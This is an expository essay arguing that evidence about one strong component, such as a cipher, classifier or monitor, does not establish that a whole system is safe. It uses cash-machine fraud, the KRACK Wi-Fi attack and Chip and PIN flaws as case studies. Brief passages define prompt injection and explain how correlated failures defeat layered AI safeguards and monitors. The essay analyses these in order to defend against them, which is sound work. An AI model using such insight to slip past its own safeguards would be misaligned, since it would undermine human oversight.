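# Mistaking a strong component for a secure system in AI safety arguments

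## How a strong part comes to stand for a safe system

Arguments about the safety of computer systems, AI systems among them, often rest on evidence about one part. Engineers test the part, the part holds, and somebody concludes that the whole is safe. The reasoning fits on two lines:

> Nobody can break the cipher that protects this hospital's patient records.
> Therefore the records will stay private.

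The first line may well be true, but the second does not follow from it. A clerk with a valid login can read the records, and a careless colleague can send them to the wrong address, without anyone breaking the cipher.

The first line is a component claim, a statement about one part under stated conditions. The second is a system claim, a statement that the whole arrangement of machines, people and procedures will not lead to a certain kind of harm. Component claims are useful because other people can repeat the test, vary it and measure the result. But patients, customers and regulators mostly want to know whether the system claim is true, and it is a mistake to offer them the component claim as if it settled that question.

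### The missing premises

Without the hospital, the argument has this form: part C resists attack A; therefore system S is safe. That is invalid as it stands. Three further premises would repair it:

1. Every route to the harm passes through C.
2. C works under the same conditions in S as it did in the test.
3. The threat model is complete.

A threat model lists the attackers, abilities and routes of attack that a defence should withstand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines it a little more narrowly, as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do.

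The conclusion follows from these three premises. Anyone who wants to cause the harm has to get past C. Attack A covers everything they could try against C, because the threat model is complete. C behaves in deployment as it did in testing, so A fails there too and the harm does not occur. But people who argue this way seldom state the premises, and further testing of C cannot establish them, because all three are at least partly about the rest of the system and the world around it.

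The premise about routes most often leaves out three kinds: side channels, insiders and seams. A side channel leaks information through a by-product of the system's operation, such as timing or message size. If the cancer clinic sends longer messages than the eye clinic, someone watching the network can guess who has cancer without decrypting anything. An insider is a person with legitimate access, including contractors and suppliers' staff. The cipher decrypts records for the billing contractor, as designed. A seam is a place where two parts or organisations meet and each relies on an assumption about the other. For example, the hospital and the laboratory each assume that the other checks who collects test results.

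A gap between parts of a system can cause a disaster even without an attacker. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally checked them, but he had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, as officers often did. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were closed.

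The premise about conditions fails when people move a part to a new setting and assume its good record still applies. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of software that tracked position and motion in the Ariane 4 rocket. It was safe in that launcher, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument at Boeing, which told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 airliner needed no more evidence than its successful record in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version had important differences, which nobody told the pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

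As Owotogbe and colleagues point out, showing that a system withstands one kind of disturbance does not show that it withstands another. An image-recognition model that stays accurate when testers add random noise to the pictures may still fail in fog. Test results can also become outdated, because the model, the incoming data or the surroundings may change after release.

Completeness of the threat model is the hardest of the three to check, because readers can't see what was left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this problem in *Fault Trees*, using the diagrams that engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong into branches. People were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of a tree. Presenting one branch as two also made that part of the problem seem more important. Similarly, a long technical report on a cipher divides one branch very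 finely, and its readers are unlikely to notice that the branches for clerks and contractors are missing.

Specialists leave things out too. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 publications and drew up a list of 43 requirements for an audit of AI robustness. They then showed the list to 128 practitioners, whose comments led them to add a 44th requirement, on external components and the supply chain.

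### Composition, reliability and safety

Logicians call the wider family of mistakes the fallacy of composition, which means wrongly transferring a property of the parts to the whole. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, every member of an investigative team may be an excellent researcher, but the team may still be a poor one if its members cannot work together. Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Fallacy of Composition*, says that theorists have given the fallacy little attention and textbooks illustrate it with trivial examples, although some people consider it ubiquitous and highly significant.

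Many inferences from parts to wholes are sound. If every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst give two conditions for a property to transfer in this way. The property must be absolute, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard, and it must not depend on how the parts fit together. Green peas make a green heap because "green" meets both conditions. Small peas can make a large heap, since peas and heaps are judged small by different standards. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, yet together they make table salt, because whether a substance is poisonous depends on its structure.

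Van Eemeren and Grootendorst list "strong" among the properties that do not transfer from the parts to the whole. Whether something is strong depends on the standard applied and on how the parts are arranged, and the same is true of "secure". Cryptographers call a cipher secure if nobody can recover a message without the key, while patients call a hospital secure if strangers cannot learn their diagnoses. The same cipher with the same key protects the hospital's records if the key is kept in a locked device, but not if someone has taped the key to the server.

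The safety argument usually starts from one part of the system, whereas textbook cases of composition start from all the parts. Testing the other parts as well helps, but it still doesn't show that the whole system is safe. Leveson gives the clearest account of why. She is a professor at MIT and a leading figure in system safety, and she told MIT News that aerospace engineers created the discipline in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles.

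Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers tend to conflate. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. In one of her examples, a laboratory test can measure a valve's reliability but can't show whether the chemical plant is safe, because that depends on how the valve relates to everything else in the plant. Another example is a gun, which may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert. Firing it in a crowded shopping mall is plainly unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable there.

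The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows that a system can fail even when its parts work as specified. During the descent, the landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had touched down, so the onboard software shut off the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications. Testing each of them separately, even a thousand times, would not have revealed the fault, which lay in an interaction that the designers had not considered.

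High reliability is not sufficient for safety. Leveson argues that it is not necessary either, because designers can build a system so that its unreliable parts fail harmlessly. Measuring the reliability of the whole system does not solve the problem, since a chemical plant can make its product very reliably while poisoning the neighbourhood.

Her wording is sometimes stronger than the argument needs. In the book, she calls statements about a valve's safety meaningless without its context, and she concedes in a footnote that treating even reliability as purely a property of the component is somewhat of an oversimplification, since heat or magnetic interference can change how a part performs. In Communications of the ACM, she says more mildly that safety is "primarily" a system property, and grants that components have hazards of their own, such as a valve's sharp edges. The argument here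 needs only the milder claim that evidence about a part may be relevant to the safety of the whole, but nobody can say how relevant without looking at the whole.

Several writers have applied the distinction to AI. Kroll and colleagues treat a model's scores on tests of safety, alignment or robustness as component-level results. They consider these results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each half of Leveson's thesis. A face-recognition system can work flawlessly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong can still be used safely in aviation, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Other researchers dispute that safety lies wholly outside the model.

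AI developers make component claims about several kinds of parts. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that labels text or actions as allowed or forbidden. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. A monitor is a person or program that watches a system's behaviour and raises alerts. Much of the evidence about these parts comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail. Developers may then gather this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One form of attack is prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or message that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. It can do damage even when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

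### Many routes, or many layers

Simple arithmetic shows how much a strong part can contribute. All the figures that follow are illustrative; nobody measured them.

Suppose that there are several routes to the same loss, that any one of them is enough, and that they succeed or fail independently. Write p₁ for the chance of loss through the first route, p₂ for the second, and so on. The loss fails to happen only if every route fails, so one multiplies the chances of failure together and subtracts the result from one:

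P(loss) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose that over a year the hospital's cipher has a 0.1% chance of exposing the records, a side channel 5%, an insider 3%, and the connection with the laboratory 10%. If these risks are independent, P(loss) = 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 17.1%. The table shows the effect of changing one thing and leaving the rest alone.

| Change | Chance of loss |
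|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
| Make the cipher perfect | 17.1% |
| Halve the risk at the seam, to 5% | 12.5% |
| Close the seam entirely | 7.9% |
| Replace the cipher with one that fails half the time | 58.5% |

A perfect cipher lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who took the cipher's 0.1% as the risk for the whole hospital would underestimate it by a factor of about 170. People who start from a small figure for one part tend to estimate too low a figure for the whole. But improving the cipher helps so little only because it is already strong. A hospital that concluded from this arithmetic that ciphers are unimportant would soon be in the situation shown in the last row.

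The result of this calculation depends little on the assumption that the routes are independent. However the routes are connected, the chance of loss is at least 10%, the chance of the most likely route, and at most 18.1%, the sum of the chances of all four.

A much weaker assumption is that attacks fall on the routes at random. Storms and wear on bearings are not aimed at the weakest point, but an attacker who can choose a route will ignore the cipher and attack the seam. If the 10% figure is the chance of success on a single try, and each try is independent, an attacker who can come back has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, however strong the cipher is.

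Designers can also use defence in depth, which arranges several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the safeguards fail independently, their chances of failure multiply. Three mediocre layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), the same failure rate as the excellent cipher.

This result depends on the layers failing independently. In a correlated failure, one shared cause defeats several safeguards. For example, a single stolen administrator's password might let an attacker switch off all three layers. Alignment methods that share a weakness could also fail together. Suppose that a shared cause defeats all three layers 2% of the time, and that they otherwise fail independently as before. The combined miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the rate without the shared cause. Improving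 the individual layers would barely help, because nearly all the misses come from the shared cause. If each layer missed only 5% of attacks instead of 10%, the combined rate would still be about 2.0%.

Testing the layers separately would give little warning. Each layer would miss about 11.8% of attacks instead of 10%, and the testers could not tell from that figure whether the extra misses fell on the same attacks in all three. To find out, they would have to run the same attacks against all the layers and compare the misses.

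Risk assessments usually assume that failures are independent, Leveson writes in Communications of the ACM, and most count only random hardware failures. She has examined hundreds of accident reports, and says that virtually every one concerned a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. A collection of accidents cannot reveal how often such assessments are right, so this is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem. It is better evidence that a low risk estimate gives little protection against whatever the assessment left out. Kroll and colleagues object on similar grounds to the "Swiss cheese model", a popular picture of defence in depth. Each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model treats failures as random, but an attacker looks for the place where the holes line up, and a shared cause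 puts a hole in the same place in every slice.

An extra layer can also create a new way for the system to fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

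## Cash machines with sound encryption and stolen money

In the early 1990s, customers of British banks complained of "phantom withdrawals", cash taken from their accounts through cash machines without their knowledge. The banks argued much as the imaginary hospital did. They said their systems were secure, so the customers must be lying, mistaken or the victims of friends and relatives. According to Stajano's (2025) biographical memoir, *Ross John Anderson*, 2,000 customers sued 13 banks for £2 million. The customers hired Ross Anderson as an expert witness because almost everyone else who understood the machines well worked for a bank or a bank's supplier. Anderson had spent three years at Barclays and was starting a doctorate at Cambridge.

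That work led to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, studied statements from the plaintiffs and other victims, and searched the literature. He also drew on his years designing cryptographic equipment for financial companies. He left many of the banks unnamed for legal reasons.

### From account number to PIN

Most cash machines used some variant of a system that IBM had developed. The bank computed each customer's PIN from the account number, using a secret "PIN key" and a published cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Anderson gives this example:

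| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Account number | 8807012345691715 |
| PIN key (secret) | FEFEFEFEFEFEFEFE |
| Output of DES | A2CE126C69AEC82D |
| Output in decimal digits | 0224126269042823 |
| Natural PIN | 0224 |
| Offset | 6565 |
| Customer's PIN | 6789 |

DES encrypts the account number with the key. The output contains letters as well as digits, so the bank replaces A with 0, B with 1 and so on up to F with 5. The first four digits are the "natural PIN", which here is 0224. The bank then adds an offset so that customers can choose their own PIN, but this does not improve security. This customer wanted 6789, so the offset is 6789 − 0224 = 6565.

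Only the PIN key has to be secret, but anyone who obtains it can forge a card for any account. Banks therefore meant to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two members of staff conspired. The central computer sent the PIN key to each machine encrypted under a second key, and two officials separately carried the two components of the second key to the branch. Many banks were also supposed to use a security module, which Anderson describes as basically a PC in a safe. It handled the keys and PINs so that the bank's own programmers saw them only in encrypted form.

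Banks had imported their cryptographic expertise from government, and they adopted government's threat model too. The designers of cash machines mostly feared that criminals with the skills of a signals intelligence agency might break the cipher or tap the lines and collect PINs in large numbers.

### Where the money went

Anderson found very little theft of that kind. Only two of the technical weaknesses he catalogued had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily be called implementation errors. Most of the frauds came from such errors and from bad management.

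A bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. He was an insider, a threat AI companies also have to guard against, and did not need to attack the cipher. At another bank, two departments and the internal auditors had kept theft low by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs. A manager abolished the rule to save money, and losses rose tenfold. Thieves who intercepted the post accounted for an estimated 30% of all UK payment card losses.

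Anderson's best-known figure for staff theft is a rough estimate. He reckoned that if a bank with 50,000 employees issued cards and PINs through its branches, staff might steal them about twice per business day. He based this on his claim that banks in English-speaking countries dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, often for petty thefts in which cash machines could easily play a part. But 1% of 50,000 is 500 dismissals a year, or about two per business day, so he seems to have either counted nearly every dismissal as a card theft or assumed that many thefts went undetected. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, such a bank would still have had about one theft a week.

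Some failures involved the encryption without anyone breaking it. One large UK bank wrote the encrypted PIN on each card's magnetic strip but did not tie it to the account number. The designers had assumed that an encrypted PIN was useless to anyone who couldn't decrypt it. Criminals took fifteen years to discover that this was wrong, and then stole money without decrypting anything. A small institution gave every customer the same PIN because of a programming error. Nobody noticed for a long time because secrecy rules were so strict that no employee saw any PIN except his own.

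Often the strong component was missing. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, but security module salesmen told Anderson that only 300 of these processing centres had bought and installed the devices by late 1990. The others typically did the encryption in ordinary software, where system programmers could find the PIN key without much trouble. Banks that had the right equipment also undermined it. Two different people were supposed to hold the two components of a machine's key, but branch managers were happy to give both to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around while he worked or, in the case of some older managers, because they considered using a keyboard beneath their dignity.

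If a programmer experimented with a live security module, it might return a warning code such as "key parity error", which showed that a decrypted key had the wrong form. The modules worked as intended, but few banks had written the software to pick up these codes and pass them to someone who could act. The vendors had assumed that their customers either had the expertise to build the rest of the system or would hire people who did.

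Anderson also cites W. R. Price's survey of US defence organisations, which found that the availability of "trusted components" had made designers complacent. They picked a class of component and used its description as the security specification for the whole system, without working out what the system needed.

Nobody knew how often the machines went wrong. In June 1992, the minister responsible for bank regulation said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily transactions. The litigation pushed the official figure up to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, and by November 1 in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson's best guess was 1 in 10,000, or 300 a day, because branch staff still turned complainants away and many people overlooked a single wrong debit. At that rate, about one in four customers who used a machine every week for 50 years would have a problem. His guess includes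 bookkeeping errors as well as theft, but the official rate itself rose 44-fold in five months, which suggests that the first figure was low mostly because the banks had barely looked for errors.

### How complaints became evidence against customers

Anderson returned to the court cases in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994). In many of them, the bank's argument went roughly like this:

> Secure hardware generates and checks our PINs, so no staff member can know them.
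> Therefore any disputed withdrawal is the customer's fault.

Even where the first line was true, a clerk could issue an extra card. But the argument did more damage than ordinary overconfidence, because it turned each complaint into evidence against the person who made it. If the system cannot fail, every customer who reports a failure must be careless or dishonest, however many there are. When the woman in Hastings complained, her bank did not believe her and harassed her, and the truth came out only because the clerk had an attack of conscience. In 1985, a teenage girl in Ashton under Lyme pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father because her lawyers told her she had no defence. It later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error and there had been no theft.

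The banks also used a statistical argument to blame customers, but it overlooked theft by their own staff. They said a computer security problem would produce disputed withdrawals at random all over the country. Most of the disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks concluded that the customer must have been careless with the card and PIN. But a clerk who steals from local customers will probably use local machines too. If, to use invented figures, 90% of withdrawals due to careless customers and 90% of thefts by staff were local, learning that a withdrawal was local would not change the odds between the two explanations. The banks had compared negligence only with a fault in the central computer, much as the people in Fischhoff's experiments overlooked the missing branches of a diagram. They therefore counted local thefts by staff as evidence of customer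 carelessness and became more confident in their systems.

This confidence also made theft easier. Anderson points out that staff had less reason to fear getting caught if the bank dismissed complaints. And because the banks kept no central record of complaints, they couldn't look for patterns that might have led them to the thieves.

John Munden, a police constable near Cambridge, came back from a holiday in Greece in September 1992 to find his account at the Halifax building society empty. As Anderson recounted in the RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about computer risks, the Halifax told Munden that it had confidence in the security of its system, so he "must be mistaken or lying". When he persisted, it reported him for attempted fraud, and magistrates convicted him in February 1994. The trial revealed that the Halifax had no security manager, had not investigated another 150 to 200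 disputed transactions, and encrypted its PINs in software rather than in a security module, the part that was supposed to make such systems secure. Munden won his appeal in July 1996 after the judge refused to admit computer evidence that the defence had been unable to test, but nobody established who had taken the money.

American banks could not argue this way for long. In *Judd v Citibank*, the judge did not let the bank rely on the supposed infallibility of its machines, because this put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. US banks then had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British bankers predicted that such a rule would lead to a huge number of false claims, but false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

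Anderson found that British banks and building societies had by then adopted security modules, while most US banks still encrypted PINs in software, even though the US banks bore the losses. He concluded that the real function of the modules was "due diligence", because British banks wanted to be able to cite them in disputes with customers. The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two countries differed in other ways and the Halifax went to court without any modules to cite.

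### How much the cases prove

The encryption was still useful, because where the keys stayed secret, technicians could not work out customers' PINs on their test equipment. At one bank, programmers had never set up proper master keys for the encryption software, and technicians found that they could do this. Some of them sold the service to local criminals with stolen cards.

Codebreaking may also have been rare partly because the cipher worked well enough that thieves used other methods. Anderson did not rule out such attacks, and he cited a Canadian estimate that finding a key shared between banks by trying every possibility would cost about £30,000 in computer time. He also complained that most research and development in computer security was of marginal relevance to real needs. His evidence supports this in the sense that better ciphers would have prevented few of the thefts, but it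 doesn't support the idea that banks could have managed with worse ones.

Anderson's sample also has limits. The cases came from litigation and interviews, he was working for the plaintiffs, and he gives no breakdown of total losses by cause. His claim about "most frauds" is therefore an expert's judgement about the cases he could find. A thief who broke the cipher and never got caught would have left only a few more phantom withdrawals, which the banks would have blamed on customers. Anderson's view has some outside support. After hearing him speak at a workshop in 1993, a senior scientist at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, said that the vast majority of security failures occurred at the level of implementation detail. That is only one official's remark, and the agency's own threat profiles were classified.

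These limits matter much less for the banks' claim of infallibility. The banks said that nobody could withdraw money without the card and PIN issued to the customer, and a single clerk with an extra card is enough to refute that. *How ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking* (Arthur, 2005) reports that the banks' solicitors admitted one by one in court in May 1993 that the banks' systems were not infallible. The article relies on papers from Alistair Kelman, the customers' former barrister, who was trying to get paid for the case. If Kelman's account is right, the magistrates convicted Munden nine months after that admission.

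### Chip cards and the missing agreement

British banks later moved from magnetic strips to cards with a chip, a system called "Chip and PIN". The chip was meant to stop counterfeiting, and the PIN to stop thieves from using stolen cards. The old argument continued after the change, as Anderson described on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (January 2008). Jane Badger had complained about cash withdrawals she did not recognise. Her bank, Egg, claimed that its systems were secure, so she must be trying to defraud it. Egg produced a printout with a transaction code to show that the machine had read the chip on her own card, but the explanation of the code could equally have meant that the machine had read the magnetic strip. Anderson advised her lawyers to demand the original logs. The prosecution gave up, and the judge found no case to answer.

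Two years later, *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed that a thief could pay in a shop with a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. Anderson was one of the four researchers. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Cambridge researchers show that the Chip and PIN system is vulnerable to fraud* (2010), they tested cards from most major UK banks, and all were vulnerable.

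A purchase involves the card, the shop's terminal and the bank that issued the card. Without breaking a cipher, the researchers got the terminal to register a correct PIN while the card registered that no PIN check had taken place. The bank received a cryptographically protected report of the purchase, but the report did not state clearly how the shop had checked the customer, so the bank could not spot the contradiction. The designers had assumed that the card and the terminal would register the same result for the PIN check, but nothing in the system ensured this. The stronger ways to prove a card genuine that banks were already planning would not have helped, because the stolen card was genuine.

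The flaw also produced false evidence. The receipt read "Verified by PIN", and in a 2009 case the bank and a government-approved adjudicator had relied on those words to hold a customer liable. Murdoch and colleagues thought their attack might explain some of the disputes customers had brought to them, but they did not show that it explained any particular one.

Cash machines were not affected, because there the bank checks the PIN itself. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell after chip and PIN was introduced. But total fraud losses, after a dip, rose from £563 million in 2004 to £704 million in 2008. According to Murdoch and colleagues, the new cards had probably moved fraud elsewhere rather than eliminated it.

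The UK Cards Association, which represented the industry, responded that this complicated method would "never present a real threat to our customers' cards". *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) reports that in May 2011 investigators caught criminals who had stolen cards in France and exploited a variant of the flaw to buy more than €500,000 worth of goods in Belgium. A forensic study, *When organized crime applies academic results* (2015), puts the number of forged cards at about 40.

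## What security proofs and encryption left out in Wi-Fi and chatbots

Unlike the British banks, which offered little more than their own word that their machines were secure, the designers of Wi-Fi security had mathematical proofs. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium broke WPA2, the protocol that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. It had gone more than a decade without a serious attack apart from password guessing. Their key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, allowed someone within radio range to decrypt traffic without learning the password or breaking the cipher. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) noted that other researchers had proved that the handshake that sets up a key and the encryption that uses it were each secure, but added, "The combination was not proven secure!"

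### How the handshake and the encryption fit together

A laptop that joins a network first has to agree on a session key with the router. WPA2 does this in four messages:

1. The router sends the laptop a random number.
2. The laptop replies with a random number of its own. Each device can now compute the session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, which on a home network comes from the password.
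3. The router sends a second key, which protects messages to everyone on the network. When the laptop receives this message, it installs both keys.
4. The laptop confirms, and the router installs the session key too.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) distinguishes between deriving a key and installing it. A device that has derived a key knows it, but can only encrypt with it after installing it.

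The devices then encrypt each packet with the session key and a nonce, a number they must use only once with that key. In WPA2 the nonce is a counter that starts at zero when the key is installed and goes up by one with each packet. The cipher uses the key and nonce to produce a string of random-looking bits called a keystream. The device combines the keystream with the message bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Cryptographers write this operation as ⊕.

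Suppose that the counter repeats, so that two packets get the same keystream. Real packets are much longer, but four bits are enough to show the problem:

| | First packet | Second packet |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 1011 | 0010 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 0110 |
| Encrypted packet | 1101 | 0100 |

An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets 1101 ⊕ 0100 = 1001. Combining the two original messages gives the same result, because both packets used the same keystream and it cancels out. Much network traffic is predictable, so the eavesdropper may be able to guess the first message, 1011. They can then compute the second without breaking the cipher: 1001 ⊕ 1011 = 0010.

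Cryptographers knew this danger well, and their proofs allowed for it. Green (2017), in *Falling through the KRACKs*, describes the two results that Wi-Fi relied on. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and three colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays them. Other proofs showed that the encryption is highly secure provided that nonces never repeat. Put together, the argument for Wi-Fi looked like this:

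> The handshake gives the two devices a key that nobody else knows.
> The encryption keeps messages secret if nobody else knows the key and no nonce repeats.
> Therefore messages on the network stay secret.

Nobody had proved that nonces never repeat, and the handshake could make one repeat. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so a router that receives no confirmation sends the third message again. If the laptop had already installed the key and begun using it, then under the standard it would install the same key again and reset the counter to zero. An attacker could cause this deliberately by blocking the confirmation. The resending rule made connections more reliable, so this is another example of Leveson's point that a system can be reliable and unsafe.

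Windows and iOS did not accept the repeated message, which violated the standard but protected them from the main attack. They were still vulnerable to a weaker attack on the group key. The main attack did the most damage on Linux and Android 6.0, whose Wi-Fi software installed an all-zero key when it received the repeated message.

### Whether the proofs stayed true

Galois, a company that does this kind of verification, defended the proofs in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* (2017). It argued that KRACK did not invalidate either proof, because neither covered the behaviour in which the flaw appears, and that the earlier models matched the written standard as far as anyone knew. The attack did not contradict the proofs' main conclusions. The attacker never learned the session key from the handshake, and the theorem about encryption applied only when nonces did not repeat.

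Cremers and colleagues are more critical of the 2005 proof. It modelled the handshake as a straight sequence of messages, which left out the loops in the standard that allow a device to receive a message twice. It covered no properties of the encryption layer. It also relied on the claim that the group key's counter only ever goes up, which is false for devices that follow the standard. Any one of these simplifications was enough to hide KRACK. The theorem was valid for the model, but the model differed from real Wi-Fi devices in ways that mattered. The premise about conditions from the first section therefore failed, and rechecking the mathematics would not have revealed this.

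Galois also concedes that researchers make this kind of misunderstanding more likely. They fear that an exact account of what they proved will bore people, so they write in their abstracts that they "have proved this protocol secure". Readers who think a proof covers even slightly more than it does will stop looking in places where flaws remain. Price found the same complacency among American defence designers who had "trusted components" to choose from.

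### What a proof of the whole has to add

Two secure parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one program encrypts the message 1011 with the keystream 0110, which gives 1101. A second program, added for extra protection, then encrypts the result with the same keystream. Since 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011, the output is the original message. Either program alone gives perfect secrecy if the keystream is random and secret, but the proof for each assumes that nothing else uses the keystream.

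Combining proofs requires stating what each part needs from the others and proving that they provide it. Wi-Fi encryption needs a secret key and nonces that are never reused with that key. The 2005 proof showed that the handshake provides the secret key. A proof of the whole system must also show that no sequence of handshake messages, including lost, late and repeated ones, can turn the nonce counter back while the key stays the same.

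The 2005 paper's composition result covered the four-way handshake, the group-key handshake and TLS, which can supply the initial shared secret. It did not cover the encryption, so it did not prove that all the parts of Wi-Fi were secure together, although a reader could easily have thought it did.

Cryptographers have a more demanding standard, universal composability, which Ran Canetti set out in 2001. A cryptographer first describes an ideal service, such as a trustworthy courier who hands two people a fresh key. A protocol meets the standard if no outside program, whatever else it runs alongside the protocol, can distinguish the protocol under attack from the ideal service under a simulated attack. Engineers can then use the protocol wherever they would have trusted the courier. The guarantee still depends on describing the courier correctly. If the description omitted how often he delivers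 the same key and what the recipient does each time, a protocol could meet the standard and still have the Wi-Fi flaw.

Green thinks nobody examined how the components work together because the work is so hard. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of components, and he considered Wi-Fi close to the limit of what people can analyze unaided. He wanted machines to do the analysis, preferably on the actual code.

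### Later proofs that covered the join

The first repairs relied on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix in 2017, and the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both.

Cremers and colleagues then modeled the whole system in Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols and for attacks on them. They included both handshakes, the encryption, and a power-saving sleep mode that looks irrelevant to security but had made some of the 2018 attacks possible. The attacker in the model controls the entire network. They also made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an attacker who sees one repeated nonce learns the whole key. In this model, anything in the handshake that makes a nonce repeat can therefore give the attacker the key, so the proof has to cover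 the handshake and the encryption together.

Without repairs, the model reproduced the key reinstallation attacks. Two repairs were enough for Tamarin to prove that the keys stay secret and that each device is talking to the intended one. A laptop must not reset the nonce of a key it is already using, and it must delete the group key before it goes to sleep. The proof took about 70 intermediate results and two hours on an eight-core computer. Nearly all of that time went on two results about nonce reuse, which earlier proofs had not covered. Analyzing the composition was hard, as Green had said, but three researchers did it on an ordinary computer three years after KRACK.

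Their proof also has limits, which they list. It does not cover side channels, the rest of the Wi-Fi standard or individual manufacturers' decisions. They also did not determine whether an attacker could make a laptop reinstall a group key. Some manufacturers' Wi-Fi chips already had a flaw called Kr00k, which made them keep sending encrypted data after a device had disconnected. The standard did not call for this behaviour, so a correct proof about the standard could not rule it out.

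Galois makes a broader case for partial proofs, arguing that an exact statement of what a proof covers shows people where to look next. It compares a program to an adhesive sheet with bubbles under it. Workers who smooth one area completely can tell the next team to skip it, while those who press at random have nothing useful to pass on. Proof attempts have also found flaws directly, such as one that He and Mitchell discovered in an early version of WPA2, which led to a change in the standard. Galois's argument holds as long as somebody reads the statement and examines what the proof doesn't cover, which for Wi-Fi took twelve years.

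### Timing attacks and the seL4 kernel

Cryptographers had learned about side channels long before KRACK. In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. The RSA cipher raises numbers to a secret power. A straightforward program does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the binary form of the secret, so the total time depends on the key. Kocher's attack broke the assumption that an attacker sees only the calculation's input and output. It did not make factoring large numbers any easier, which was the subject of most mathematical work on RSA. Kocher also described a remedy called blinding, in which the program mixes a random number into the message before the calculation and removes its effect afterwards, so that the attacker cannot relate the timings to a known input.

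The best-known proof about an operating system shows how researchers can openly state what a proof leaves out. seL4 is a small kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of low-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors and showed that the kernel stops one program from reading another's secrets. But the developers warned in their published assumptions that this last result covered only the channels in their model of the hardware. They wrote that real hardware has other channels and that the proof did not cover timing.

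In January 2018, Kocher and other researchers disclosed the Spectre flaws, which affected most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own access to memory. This can leak data that the first program's checks would never have released.

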